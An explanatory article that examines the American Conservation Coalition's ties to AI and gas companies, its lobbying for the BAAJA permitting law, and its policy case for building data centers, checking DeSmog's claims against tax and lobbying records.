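# The American Conservation Coalition, its AI and gas industry funders, and its support for data centers

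## The group, the report and the permitting law

The American Conservation Coalition (ACC) is a US nonprofit that promotes conservative approaches to environmental policy. *How a Republican Conservation Group Became a Data Center Booster* (Green, 2026), an investigation for the climate news site DeSmog, reported that ACC and its sister organization had partnered with AI and gas companies to promote data centers, with financial support from some of the companies that stood to gain. It also reported that the two groups were lobbying for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a federal permitting bill that would make data centers easier to build. The bill was still before the Senate when DeSmog published the piece on 13 November 2026. President Trump signed it into law on 3 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

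### The group

The American Conservation Coalition (ACC) appears to have been founded in 2017. It marked its first anniversary with a blog post on 26 July 2018, which puts the founding at 26 July 2017, and the public broadcaster KQED also reported 2017. DeSmog dates the founding to 2018, which may come from the tax records. InfluenceWatch's *American Conservation Coalition (ACC)*, a profile in a database maintained by the conservative Capital Research Center, lists 1 February 2018 as the day the group received its tax exemption.

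Benji Backer, a conservative activist from Wisconsin, founded the group just after finishing his freshman year at the University of Washington. His first idea was a blog. Within a year he had a team of about three dozen people and chapters on 46 campuses, and Danielle Butcher, now Danielle Franz, was running operations. Franz has been chief executive since 2023, with Chris Barnard as president and Stephen Perkins as chief operating officer. Backer gave up the presidency that year and the chairmanship in July 2025, to work on a new venture called Nature Is Nonpartisan. He kept a seat on the board, according to the American Conservation Coalition's announcement, *Benji Backer Steps Down as Executive Chairman of ACC’s Board* (2025).

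ACC presented itself from the start as an alternative to existing green groups, which its founders considered too left-wing and too fond of government programs. The group's materials still describe its aim as filling an "ideological gap" in the environmental movement and name property rights, competitive markets and localism among its principles. An early profile in the environmental magazine Grist described how Backer, then 20, talked about innovation and clean energy and mostly avoided the words "climate change", because he thought they would lose him 80 percent of conservatives. He had once supported a carbon tax. ACC stayed neutral on the idea, but the anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist still attacked the group over it.

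Green fairly cites that profile as an example of how the press first received ACC. Her other example, Axios' *Climate change is finally getting political cred with Republicans* (2018), is weaker because it does not mention ACC. It is about Republicans in Congress, chiefly Carlos Curbelo of Florida and his carbon tax bill. The Sierra Club, one of the oldest established green groups, gave Backer a friendly hearing in *College Republicans Want Their Party to Confront Climate Change*, which is better evidence of ACC's early welcome.

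The group then grew quickly. It had chapters on 220 campuses by July 2020, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *These college conservatives say climate change is real* (2020). Membership rose from 40,000 in 2023 to roughly 60,000 at the end of 2024 and 100,000 at the end of 2025, a year earlier than the group had hoped, according to American Conservation Coalition's *ACC Reaches 100,000 Grassroots Members in 2025* (2026). DeSmog puts membership at about 150,000 in November 2026. The counts up to 2025 are the group's own.

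Its agenda, or at least its emphasis, had also changed. When Grist covered the group again in January 2025, ACC's top three priorities were nuclear energy, permitting reform (changes to the reviews, deadlines and lawsuits that stand between a proposed project and its construction) and beating China at all kinds of energy production, including oil and gas. *Green group looks to use its clout with Republicans* (Cama, 2025) reported that ACC had built ties over several years with people who later joined Trump's Cabinet, and that it co-hosted a party for influencers with TikTok on the eve of the inauguration.

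### Two nonprofits with nearly the same name

"ACC" is two organizations. The American Conservation Coalition is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, and American Conservation Coalition Action (ACC Action) is a "social welfare" organization under section 501(c)(4). Neither pays income tax on the gifts it receives. Donors can deduct gifts to the charity from their taxable income, but not gifts to ACC Action.

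In return for the deduction, a charity accepts limits on politics. It may not support or oppose candidates, and it may lobby, or try to influence legislation, only as an insubstantial part of its work. Because "insubstantial" is vague, Congress lets charities choose a formula instead: 20 percent of the first $500,000 of annual spending on the charity's purposes, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000, and 5 percent of the rest, with the total capped at $1 million. ACC spent $6.39 million in 2025, according to *American Conservation Coalition Inc*, a page of tax data from the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. If nearly all of that counted, the formula would allow ACC about $470,000 of lobbying a year, of which no more than a quarter could go toward urging the public to contact lawmakers. Research and education mostly don't count as lobbying, so a charity can publish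 as many policy papers as it likes, provided they present the facts fully and fairly.

As a 501(c)(4) group, ACC Action can spend its whole budget on lobbying that serves its purpose, and it can back candidates as long as electioneering is not its main activity. In its tax return for 2024, ACC Action (2025) reported endorsing 42 candidates, 36 of whom won, and holding Capitol Hill meetings in support of two bills, the ADVANCE Act on nuclear licensing and the EXPLORE Act on outdoor recreation. It also reported advocacy on permitting reform, two years before BAAJA.

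Charities and 501(c)(4) groups must both file an annual return, Form 990, that anyone can read, but both may remove donors' names from the public copy. A charity must give the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) the names of its large donors, while a 501(c)(4) group has not had to do so since 2020. ACC Action's public return for 2024 lists 16 gifts of between $25,000 and $200,000, which make up all but $1,666 of the year's contributions, without naming the donors. Outsiders who want to know who funds either group therefore have to look elsewhere, such as in the grant lists that private foundations must publish or in announcements by the groups and their sponsors.

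There is also a political action committee, ACC PAC (2026), which raises money for election campaigns. It files with the Federal Election Commission and must name anyone who gives it more than $200 in a year.

The same three people, Franz, Barnard and Perkins, run both nonprofits. The charity, ACC, is much larger and pays nearly all of their salaries. In 2024, Franz received about $121,500 from ACC and about $9,300 from ACC Action, according to ProPublica's data on the charity and its *American Conservation Coalition Action Inc*. The boards overlap less. ACC Action's *Building The Future Today* lists the group's directors, who include Collin O'Mara, head of the National Wildlife Federation, and Gerrit Lansing, founder of the Republican fundraising platform WinRed.

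The groups' names seem to have changed, so "ACC" in older records may mean either the lobbying group or the charity. InfluenceWatch's 2018 revenue figure for "ACC", $224,043, matches ProPublica's figure for ACC Action, and InfluenceWatch calls the charity of that time "ACC Campus". It appears that the lobbying group used the name "ACC" first and the charity took it over later.

### What an AI data center is, and why it needs so much power

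A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that do work for people elsewhere. Companies have built them for decades to store files and run websites. AI data centers hold large numbers of specialized chips, mostly graphics processors, to do the enormous amount of arithmetic that AI models require. Developers use the chips to train models, which can take tens of thousands of chips weeks or months, and then to run the trained models to answer users' requests.

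Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws up to 700 watts. A data center with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone. It needs about twice that in total to run the rest of the servers, the network equipment and the cooling, which must remove the heat that chips produce from nearly all the electricity they use. Newer chips draw more, and developers now plan campuses of a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) or more. Running at full load for a year, a one-gigawatt campus would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours, roughly as much as 800,000 American homes.

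Most of this demand continues day and night, because idle chips are expensive. An operator can get the power from the public grid, which may need new lines, substations and power plants. Or it can build generators on its own site, which the industry calls behind-the-meter power. Either way, the project involves energy infrastructure as well as buildings, and each part can need its own permits.

### Local, state and federal permits

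Local governments decide whether a developer can build a data center on a particular site. Counties and cities divide their land into zones and set which uses each zone allows. A developer often needs the local board to rezone the site or grant a special permit, which the board can approve or reject after a public hearing.

States regulate many of the effects that a data center and its power supply have on their surroundings. State agencies usually issue the air pollution permits for backup diesel generators and on-site gas turbines, although the standards come from the federal Clean Air Act. Most states also regulate how much water a site may take and what it may discharge. State utility commissions rule on many new power lines and on the rates customers pay.

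Federal agencies are involved only at particular points. The Army Corps of Engineers must approve the filling of certain wetlands and streams. The Bureau of Land Management decides who may build on the public land it manages, which covers large parts of the West. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves interstate gas pipelines.

Decisions like these can bring in the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed in 1970. NEPA requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of an action before they take it, including when they approve or fund someone else's project. For kinds of action that rarely do much harm, an agency can apply a categorical exclusion and skip the detailed study. If it is unsure how serious the effects will be, it writes a fairly short environmental assessment. For projects with significant effects, it must write a full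 environmental impact statement, which has often taken years. NEPA allows an agency to approve a harmful project as long as it has properly studied the harm. Opponents enforce the law largely by suing agencies over inadequate studies.

A private project's federal nexus is the federal permit, land or money that brings it under this kind of review. A data center campus on private farmland, with no protected wetlands and a connection to the local utility, may need no federal approval, in which case NEPA does not apply to its construction. The same campus on Bureau of Land Management land needs the bureau's permission, and the bureau has to carry out a NEPA review first. The farmland campus might also depend on a power plant whose gas arrives through a new interstate pipeline, which has a federal nexus even though the data center has none. A federal permitting law can therefore matter a good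 deal to data centers that never apply for a federal permit, but the county still votes on their zoning.

### How BAAJA became law

BAAJA changes the federal part of this system. CBS News, in *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform bill*, described it as the biggest overhaul in decades of permitting for energy and infrastructure projects, one that set labor unions and the clean energy industry against environmental and tribal groups. It took nine weeks to get from introduction to signature:

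- 30 September 2026: senators introduced the bill as S. 5653. ACC Action publicly urged its passage two days later.
- 19 November: the Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33.
- 1 December: the House passed it by 249 votes to 176.
- 3 December: President Trump signed it.

The bill's number changed because the Senate put its text into an existing House bill, H.R. 2347, which became law. Republicans supplied most of the Senate votes for it, but it also had Democratic support. About twenty Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, voted to advance it in an earlier procedural vote that passed 70 to 27, and only two Republicans voted against. Those details come from No Dirty Data Center Deal, a campaign against the bill.

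Both chambers voted in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the arrival of the new Congress in January. Opponents objected to the haste as well as the content. The Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group that fought the bill, complained that it never had a committee hearing or vote. Groetzinger (2026), writing for the group in *House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands*, also reported that the House took up the bill under a rule that barred amendments.

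On the night of 18 November, Oregon's two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, refused to agree to a schedule for votes on amendments, which held up the permitting bill for a day. The dispute was over an attempt to keep data centers off public lands, according to Groetzinger (2026) in *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction*.

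## What DeSmog reported and what the records can show

Green published her investigation six days before the Senate passed BAAJA. She reported that ACC had acted with financial support from Amazon, Anthropic, ExxonMobil and Continental Resources, and from right-leaning nonprofits and foundations. She also reported that since 2025 ACC and ACC Action had:

- hosted at least three "energy freedom" events with Cabinet secretaries as headliners
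- published "energy dominance" study guides
- published frameworks for reforming electricity transmission, aimed at policymakers
- spent $300,000 lobbying for two federal bills, one of them BAAJA

ACC's own announcements confirm the events. The lobbying figure is plausible, although federal lobbying reports don't show how much anyone spent on a particular bill. The corporate gifts are the hardest to check, because the public copies of the groups' tax returns leave out donors' names.

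### DeSmog's point of view

DeSmog openly criticizes fossil fuel companies and, more recently, the technology companies building data centers. James Hoggan, a Canadian public relations executive, founded the site in 2006 to expose what he saw as industry-funded misinformation about climate change. John Lefebvre, who made his money in online payments, paid for its early work. The site now asks readers for donations. It maintains databases on climate disinformation and on the network of groups tied to the Koch family.

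Green's article is part of a series called Tech vs. Climate, which covers what the site calls Big Tech's broken climate pledges and local opposition to data centers. The title of DeSmog's *Big Tech Joins Big Oil in Ruining Summer* (2026) suggests the tone. That article describes data centers' electricity as "not clean, much less renewable" and cites a projection that by 2030 they will cause nearly 400 million metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year, about as much as Australia emits.

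A site with these views will naturally look for links between an environmental group and gas companies, and may pay less attention to the group's links with solar or nuclear companies. That is a reason to check its framing, but not much reason to doubt specific facts, such as who spoke at an event.

### Money from the four companies

All four companies could gain from more data centers. Amazon builds them and rents out their computing power. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, needs large amounts of computing power. ExxonMobil and Continental Resources produce natural gas, which many power plants burn to generate electricity.

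The groups' public tax returns give no amount, date or purpose for a gift from any of the four. Nor do ACC's press releases about its campus tour and its 2026 energy summit name any of them as a sponsor. From these records, a reader can't tell whether a company made a general donation, sponsored an event or paid for joint work. What other sources do show is a set of looser connections:

- **Amazon** had a speaker on a panel about AI at an energy summit, according to Energy Workforce's *Energy at the Heart of America's AI Future*, an account by an industry association. This appears to be the April 2025 summit in Oklahoma City where ACC announced its campus tour. Amazon also sponsored a Washington energy summit that December, as DeSmog's *Amazon Sponsors AI Energy Summit Featuring Climate Deniers* (2025) reported, but a different conservative group ran it. Neither is a payment to ACC.
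- **Anthropic** had a speaker on the same AI panel. That is not a payment to ACC either.
- **ExxonMobil** is not among the speakers or participants in ACC's press releases about the tour and the 2026 summit. Those releases show no payment from it to ACC.
- **Continental Resources** was one of four presenting sponsors of the Oklahoma City summit, according to the Hamm Institute for American Energy's *National Leaders Convene to Address Energy Imperative Behind America's AI Revolution*. The institute, which is part of Oklahoma State University, runs the campus tour with ACC. Continental and its chairman, Harold Hamm, gave a combined $50 million to establish it in 2021. This money went to the institute, and the records show no payment to ACC.

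Continental has the closest connection of the four because it helped create ACC's partner. The other connections are very weak, since companies often send speakers to conferences without funding the other people on the program.

The clearest record of a company paying for an ACC event is Ascent Resources' sponsorship of the tour's stop at Ohio State University in April 2026. The American Conservation Coalition's *ACC & Hamm Institute Kick Off 2026 Energy Freedom Tour* (2026) lists Ascent, an Ohio gas producer, as the "keynote sponsor". Google took part in the same event. ACC did not publish the amount Ascent paid or say how it and the institute divided the money. Ascent isn't on DeSmog's list of four, but its sponsorship supports DeSmog's broader claim that gas companies have helped to pay for ACC's work.

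### What tax returns leave out

Besides leaving out names, Form 990 doesn't list a payment like Ascent's separately, because a nonprofit normally counts an event sponsorship as a contribution and includes it in the total. ACC received $7.32 million in contributions in 2025, which was 98.5 percent of its revenue, according to ProPublica. ProPublica's page doesn't divide that sum between companies, foundations and individuals.

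The returns do show how fast the groups have grown. ACC's revenue more than doubled in 2023, before the period DeSmog investigated, and rose by another 46 percent in 2025:

| Year | ACC revenue |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | $1.43 million |
| 2021 | $1.66 million |
| 2022 | $2.22 million |
| 2023 | $4.82 million |
| 2024 | $5.07 million |
| 2025 | $7.42 million |

ACC Action is much smaller, but its revenue quadrupled from $303,130 in 2023 to $1.23 million in 2024. Some of the 16 unnamed donors behind the increase may be companies. The 2024 return covers the year before the events DeSmog described. Returns for 2026, the year of BAAJA, are not due until May 2027, and nonprofits can get a six-month extension.

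Grants from right-leaning foundations are the easiest part of DeSmog's funding claim to check, because private foundations, including those set up by companies, have to publish their grants. Companies that give directly don't have to, though some publish lists of the policy groups they support. Donor-advised funds are charitable accounts that a sponsoring charity holds for its donors. The charity reports the grants but not whose account each came from.

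ACC offered one lead on its nonprofit backers in its January 2026 membership announcement, where it mentioned taking part in the 2023 Atlas Smart Bets Competition. This appears to be a contest run by the Atlas Network, which supports free-market groups around the world. ACC did not say whether it won any money.

ACC PAC does have to name its larger donors. It reported receiving $784,509 in 2026 up to 3 June, but its donor list can't show who paid for the tour, the publications or the lobbying.

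### The Energy Freedom events

DeSmog's count of three events is correct. The American Conservation Coalition's *Energy Freedom Tour* page lists three stops in the fall of 2025, each with a Cabinet secretary as the special guest.

ACC had announced the tour that April as a series of talks on ten campuses. According to its *ACC Announces Energy Freedom Tour Alongside Cabinet Secretaries* (2025), it made the announcement at a summit where Energy Secretary Chris Wright, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins and Environmental Protection Agency head Lee Zeldin also spoke. Wright, Burgum and Rollins later headlined one stop each.

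| Date | Stop | Main government guest | Companies taking part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | MIT | Energy Secretary Chris Wright | GE Vernova |
| 10 October 2025 | Stanford | Interior Secretary Doug Burgum | Heron Power, PG&E |
| 14 November 2025 | Texas A&M | Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins | Devon Energy, Entra1, Howard Energy |
| 15 April 2026 | Ohio State | None announced | Ascent Resources, Google, American Electric Power, First Solar, Oklo |
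| 24 April 2026 | UNC Chapel Hill | Emily Domenech, head of the federal Permitting Council | Southern Company Gas, Duke Energy |

At MIT, Wright appeared with Ernest Moniz, an energy secretary under President Obama, according to Oklahoma State University's *Energy Freedom Tour launches with Secretary of Energy, industry leaders and students* (2025). The Stanford guests included the head of the California utility PG&E, according to the American Conservation Coalition's *Secretary Burgum Supports Energy Freedom With ACC at Stanford University* (2025). At Texas A&M, Rollins joined a panel with the chief executive of Devon Energy, an oil and gas producer, according to the coalition's *ACC & Hamm Institute Conclude 2025 Leg of Energy Freedom Tour* (2025). At Chapel Hill, two utility executives spoke about North Carolina's role in the country's energy future, according to the coalition's *ACC Energy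 Freedom Tour Visits Chapel Hill* (2026).

These events are better evidence of ACC's access to the Trump administration and the energy industry than of a campaign for data centers. The tour's stated purpose was to interest students in energy careers, and students could sign up for a jobs board called the Legacy Center. Some of the publicity cites AI as a reason the country needs more energy, but ACC's press releases about the tour don't mention data centers. The companies also weren't all from AI and gas, since First Solar makes solar panels and Oklo is developing small nuclear reactors.

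ACC also co-hosts the Energy Imperatives Summit, a yearly policy conference in Washington, with the journal American Affairs and the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank. The American Conservation Coalition's *June Grassroots Round Up* (2025) reported that ACC's president, Chris Barnard, interviewed Wright on stage at the first summit. Together with the tour, that makes at least four ACC events with a Cabinet secretary. C3 News Magazine's *American Energy Dominance Is Imperative*, an opinion piece from that week, listed representatives of OpenAI and Nvidia among those due to attend and presented the summit as a discussion of how to win the AI race with China.

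The 2026 summit focused more directly on BAAJA's subject. One of its three themes was "tech-neutral" permitting reform, meaning rules that do not favor one energy source over another. The American Conservation Coalition's *ACC Co-Hosts 2026 Energy Imperatives Summit* (2026) lists speakers including Deputy Energy Secretary James Danly, members of Congress from both parties, and the chief executives of Devon, First Solar and EQT, one of the largest US gas producers. It names no sponsors.

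One of the tour's speakers may also be an ACC director. Roger Martella, an executive at GE Vernova, spoke at MIT, and ProPublica's data for 2025 lists an unpaid ACC director of the same name. This is probably the same man, which would be a closer tie to the power industry than a conference appearance. GE Vernova makes gas turbines, wind turbines and grid equipment, so it stands to gain from almost any large increase in electricity demand.

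### The study guides and the transmission framework

ACC published these itself, so the financial records are needed only to show who paid for them, and Form 990 isn't detailed enough for that. Nonprofits report their spending under a few broad programs. ACC Action, for example, put $464,999 of its 2024 spending, including about $192,000 in grants to others, under "grasstops" work, a category that covers coalition building, "thought leadership", education and advocacy. A reader can't separate the cost of a policy paper from the cost of a meeting, or match either to a donor.

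DeSmog dated ACC's support for data centers to the past year, but the group was working on the electricity needs of AI somewhat earlier. By May 2025 it had submitted formal recommendations on how to meet that demand, according to the American Conservation Coalition's *May Grassroots Round Up* (2025). In the same update, ACC described touring an offshore wind project with the utility Dominion Energy to show the value of clean energy tax credits, which Congress was then considering cutting. ACC's fullest statement on data centers is a report on their environmental impacts, which asks developers to invest in cleaner power.

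### The $300,000 in lobbying

DeSmog's figure is for lobbying by ACC and ACC Action together on two bills, which is more specific than federal lobbying reports can normally support. An organization that lobbies through its own staff files a quarterly report with a single total, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The report lists the bills and topics its lobbyists worked on, but it doesn't divide the total between them and need not state whether the organization was for or against a bill. If Green took the $300,000 from these reports, as seems likely, it covers all the groups' federal lobbying in the period, and would equal their spending on the two bills only if they lobbied on nothing else.

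The timing also makes the figure uncertain. Senators introduced BAAJA on the last day of the third quarter, so the reports available when DeSmog published covered work on the bill while senators were still drafting and negotiating it, as Geman (2026) pointed out in the Axios article *Permitting deal draws lobbying blitz as hurdles mount*. They did not cover ACC Action's public campaign for the finished bill, which included a coalition letter to Congress on 6 November. Reports for the last quarter, when both chambers voted, are due in January 2027. The $300,000 may include other issues and probably leaves out work on the bill in the last quarter, so it could be too high or too low for BAAJA.

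The second bill is most likely the SPEED Act, a House bill to shorten environmental reviews under NEPA. ACC Action (2025) praised its sponsors when they introduced it in July 2025. When the House passed it that December, ACC Action said the vote brought the country a step closer to "letting America build". But the group has endorsed several other bills on building and permitting. Its *Legislative Priorities* page, for example, lists the Mining Regulatory Clarity Act, which concerns mining companies' use of public land.

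$300,000 is a large sum for ACC Action, which spent $611,087 in total in 2024. It could probably have paid for the lobbying without new donors, though, since it ended that year with net assets of $703,152.

ProPublica's *Lobbying by American Conservation Coalition Action* shows that the group had already hired outside lobbyists to work on permitting reform, nuclear energy, critical minerals and "natural climate solutions". The lobbyists included David Schnittger, a former deputy chief of staff to House Speaker John Boehner, and Thomas Andrews, who had worked on legislative affairs in Trump's first White House.

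Lobbying reports generally leave out the cost of campus events, research and appeals to the public, although some organizations use a tax-law definition of lobbying that counts certain appeals. The reports have to name an organization that pays for a group's lobbying only if that organization gives more than $5,000 in a quarter and takes an active part in planning, supervising or controlling the work. A company could therefore give ACC Action a large sum, leave the lobbying to ACC Action's staff and not be named in the report.

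### Who else lobbied on the bill

Nobody has to report spending by bill, so there are no exact figures to compare with ACC's, but totals for all issues give a rough idea of scale. The Environmental Defense Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a large green group, spent $360,000 through its own staff in the second quarter of 2026, according to Legis1, a congressional news service. Heritage Action, a conservative advocacy group, reported about $560,000 over four quarters, also according to Legis1. ACC's $300,000 would be fairly typical for an advocacy group of this kind, depending on how many months it covers. Amazon, by contrast, has reported well over $10 million a year in recent years.

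ACC was also one of hundreds of groups advocating on permitting. In *Who is lobbying Congress on permitting reform?*, Cama (2026) found that more than 200 companies, associations and other groups reported lobbying on permitting in the last three months of 2025. Google had hired a lobbying firm for the permitting negotiations that year.

Geman found many organizations that reported lobbying on BAAJA in the third quarter of 2026. They included the Data Center Coalition, which is a trade group, the American Petroleum Institute, Chevron, BP, the utilities Duke Energy and Southern Company, the geothermal company Fervo and the Solar Energy Industries Association. Earthjustice, the Nature Conservancy and Defenders of Wildlife also reported lobbying on it.

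In their reports, some filers named the parts of the bill that mattered to them. The National Mining Association listed changes to Clean Water Act permits and limits on lawsuits against permits. The Interstate Natural Gas Association of America listed provisions on interstate gas pipelines.

DeSmog described AI companies, fossil fuel companies and ACC as among the leaders of the push for the bill. The reports support this for the two industries, but many other groups also lobbied, and ACC probably accounted for only a small share of the spending. ACC may have helped the bill's supporters more by being a conservation group on their side than by spending money.

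### ACC's response

Karly Matthews, ACC's vice president of communications, replied to DeSmog before publication. She called permitting reform a "generational opportunity" to build nuclear and geothermal plants and the transmission lines needed to meet rising demand for electricity. She said reform should not eliminate all environmental standards, but "our current anti-building mindset cannot continue."

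Matthews defended ACC's policy in her statement but did not mention data centers or gas, and she neither confirmed nor denied the payments from the four companies. Neither ACC nor any of the companies appears to have responded publicly since the article came out. Any of them could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing the amounts, dates and purposes of the gifts.

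## The group's case for building data centers

ACC's reply to DeSmog was about permits, but the group has also argued for data centers directly. It says the United States needs them to compete with China in AI, and that demand for electricity is rising quickly in any case. It also argues that slow permitting blocks clean power plants and transmission lines as well as dirty projects, and that companies can limit the remaining harm by choosing sites carefully and paying for cleaner power.

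ACC makes this case in three main documents: May 2025 recommendations on powering AI, a June 2026 report on data centers' environmental impacts, and a September 2026 proposal for rural siting. The recommendations list changes for the government to make, while the report and the siting proposal appear to leave more to developers.

### Competition with China

Green reported that ACC has promoted data centers as a strategic necessity, on the reasoning that a country that can't build and power enough of them will fall behind others in AI.

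Anthropic, which Green named as one of ACC's funders, made a similar argument in a 2025 policy report. It estimated that the country would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity for AI by 2028 to keep its lead. It expected that training the most advanced models would require 5-gigawatt data centers by then.

The American Conservation Coalition (2025) warned in its recommendations that China dominates the supply of the critical minerals used in AI. It asked the government to support research on mining, recycling and processing, speed up permits for domestic projects, and form partnerships with allies. It also asked the government to add copper and electrical steel, used in wiring and transformers, to its list of critical minerals. A data center boom increases demand for these materials, so without new sources it could make the United States more dependent on China, at least for a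 while.

Arguing for national AI capacity is easier than justifying any particular project, because the country could need many data centers without needing one on a given piece of farmland or public land.

### Rising demand for electricity

ACC's recommendations cite a forecast that US electricity demand will grow by nearly 16 percent by 2029, "driven in part by AI and data centers". *Permitting reform is critical to meeting our AI moon shot*, published by ACC's ally C3 News Magazine, quoted Energy Secretary Chris Wright's estimate that AI and data centers would require 100 gigawatts of new "firm" capacity (power available at any hour) within five years. The magazine calculated that this would be enough for about 72 million homes, or nearly half the homes in the country.

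ACC treats this growth in electricity demand as a given and asks how to meet it. That is only partly right. New factories and electric vehicles would require more power even without AI, but data centers also contribute to the growth, and building fewer of them would reduce it. ACC's argument is stronger for a single county or state, because a developer that is turned away will probably build elsewhere, and national demand will hardly change.

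A shortage of electricity also harms the environment, which gives a conservation group a reason to care how quickly power plants are built. When new plants are built too slowly, utilities tend to keep old coal plants open, and several have delayed closures as data center demand has grown.

ACC recommends meeting some of the new demand without new plants and lines, by using grid-enhancing technologies such as sensors that show operators how much power a line can safely carry in the day's weather. The group says these technologies can raise transmission capacity by 20 to 40 percent, at much lower cost and with less disruption than a new line.

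It also recommends energy efficiency. It proposes transferring Energy Star, the federal label for efficient appliances and buildings, to a private operator that would fund the program by charging for certification and use of the brand. ACC estimated the savings at about $33 million a year and offered to introduce the administration to organizations ready to take over.

### Slow permits and clean power

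The American Conservation Coalition's support for data centers fits best with its environmental aims on the issue of permitting. The group says that projects needing a high level of environmental review take an average of four years to permit, and that major transmission lines can take a decade or more. It also says the grid must at least double in size by 2050. While waiting for a permit, a developer pays for land, engineers and lawyers without earning anything, and may lose financing or customers.

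Clean energy projects are often exposed to these delays. Long transmission lines tend to cross federal land, and much of the country's best geothermal heat lies under federal land in the West, where exploration, drilling and the power plant may each need a review. Barnard, writing to Congress as ACC Action's president, said next-generation geothermal could provide up to 300 gigawatts by 2050. Next-generation plants use oil and gas drilling methods to reach heat in places without natural hot water reservoirs. US geothermal plants have a capacity of only about 4 gigawatts today, so 300 seems to be an optimistic upper limit.

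A federal agency may also have to complete a NEPA review before doing conservation work, such as thinning a forest or restoring a wetland. ACC Action said the SPEED Act, the House bill on NEPA reviews, would help "commonsense conservation practices" as well as all forms of energy.

ACC's recommendations would change the review process in several ways:

- Agencies would study a narrower range of effects.
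- Clearer thresholds would determine when a project needs a review at all.
- Many more projects would qualify for categorical exclusions, including grid work on land that earlier construction has already disturbed.
- Opponents would face tighter limits on lawsuits, and courts would have timelines for deciding them.

About three weeks after ACC published its list, the Supreme Court narrowed reviews largely as the group had proposed. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, it ruled that agencies do not have to study the effects of separate projects upstream or downstream of the one they are reviewing, and it told judges to defer more to agencies' choices about what to study.

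ACC argues that lawsuits delay projects without doing much for the environment or public safety, noting that agencies win about 80 percent of appeals. But agencies still lose about one appeal in five, and the figure doesn't account for any bad reviews that the threat of a lawsuit prevented. That threat also encourages agencies to write longer studies than the decision requires.

ACC wants to simplify the federal government's "backstop" authority over siting transmission lines. This authority lets FERC approve certain important lines when a state has refused or failed to act. Federal approval can also let a developer take rights-of-way across private land, with compensation. This is in tension with ACC's principles of localism and property rights, but a line through several states is hard to build if any one of them can stop it.

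ACC asked the administration to apply faster permitting to every energy source, including natural gas. It granted that renewables have "intermittency problems" but said they could supply cheap power quickly, including behind the meter at the data center.

### What ACC asks of developers

The advice in the June 2026 report is more selective about energy sources than the permitting recommendations are. In the passage Green quoted, ACC said data centers should invest in clean power by using "innovative sources such as advanced nuclear, geothermal, and renewables + storage." Its examples do not include gas. ACC seems to want the government to treat energy sources alike and companies to prefer the cleaner ones. Developers are not legally required to follow this advice, so the environmental benefit depends heavily on what power they choose to buy.

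The Crane Clean Energy Center in Pennsylvania is a good example of data center money paying for power without direct carbon emissions. Crane is the new name for the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Its owner, Constellation, decided to restart it after Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy its power for 20 years to match the electricity use of Microsoft's data centers. ACC says its leaders testified in favor of the restart. Few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart, so most new nuclear power would have to come from new plants, which are much slower and riskier to build.

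On land use, ACC favors persuasion and prices over bans. Bolt (2026) described the rural siting proposal as "market-driven" and "farmland-friendly" in *The American Conservation Coalition Just Offered a Realistic Path Forward*, an article for the conservative site Townhall. The proposal also appears to steer developers toward brownfields, which are former industrial or commercial sites that may be contaminated. A brownfield may already have roads and a strong grid connection, and building there spares farmland, but the developer may have to pay for a cleanup first.

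Some Republicans want firmer protection for farmland. Legislators in Pennsylvania and elsewhere have considered blocking the sale of prime farmland for data centers, according to *Data Centers Have a Farmland Problem, Too*, an article from the energy and climate news site Heatmap. The article also reported that farm owners across the country were rejecting large offers from developers.

Those refusals support ACC's argument because they show that owners who value their land as farmland can keep it without a ban. But a market protects owners better than it protects their neighbors. If one farmer sells, the people next door may end up living beside a data center though they had no part in the sale, and they can influence what the developer builds only through zoning.

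ACC's May 2025 recommendations do not mention the water that many data centers use for cooling. Its broader platform, *A bold vision for clean American Energy*, calls for "innovative, bottom-up solutions" to conserve water. This suggests that ACC would leave water use to companies, communities and states rather than seek a new federal limit.

Burdens on neighbors are the one area where the American Conservation Coalition (ACC) explicitly looks to public rules, at least for the grid. It asked for "fair and reasonable cost allocation" for large transmission lines. Regulators would have to set or approve that allocation, and they could call it fair either to charge a data center for every upgrade it makes necessary or to spread the cost among all the customers who benefit from a stronger grid. The request doesn't cover noise, truck traffic or the loss of a view.

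Most of the legal changes ACC seeks would therefore bind agencies, courts and states. Developers would still have to follow existing pollution and zoning laws. Beyond those laws, ACC's main requests to developers appear to be voluntary.

### Why ACC prefers markets to mandates

This division of responsibility fits the founders' original distrust of government programs. ACC's *Response to Docket No. DOE-HQ-2025-0207* (2025), a comment on a federal climate report, called for conservatives to lead on energy dominance while reducing emissions. In ACC's view, these goals are compatible because better technology can make clean energy cheap enough for people to choose it without being forced.

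The argument has a serious environmental basis. Congress wrote much of American environmental law around 1970, when the main task was to stop or clean up harmful projects. Cutting carbon emissions also requires building many new projects, such as power lines and nuclear plants, and a process designed to stop harmful projects can block these too. An environmentalist may support easier permits for this reason, without any particular interest in AI.

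ACC takes a similar approach to farm policy. ACC Action (2025) said it had promoted voluntary conservation programs for farmers since 2023, through op-eds, farm visits and more than 24,000 contacts between its members and their representatives. Such programs typically pay farmers to protect soil, water or wildlife habitat.

As that example suggests, ACC's belief in markets doesn't rule out government money. The group defended clean energy tax credits in 2025, including those for offshore wind. In its July statement, ACC Action highlighted Wright's support for tax credits for nuclear and geothermal energy and for the Energy Department's loan program. ACC objects much more to mandates than to subsidies, so it could consistently support public money for a geothermal plant that serves a data center while opposing a law that required the data center to use geothermal power.

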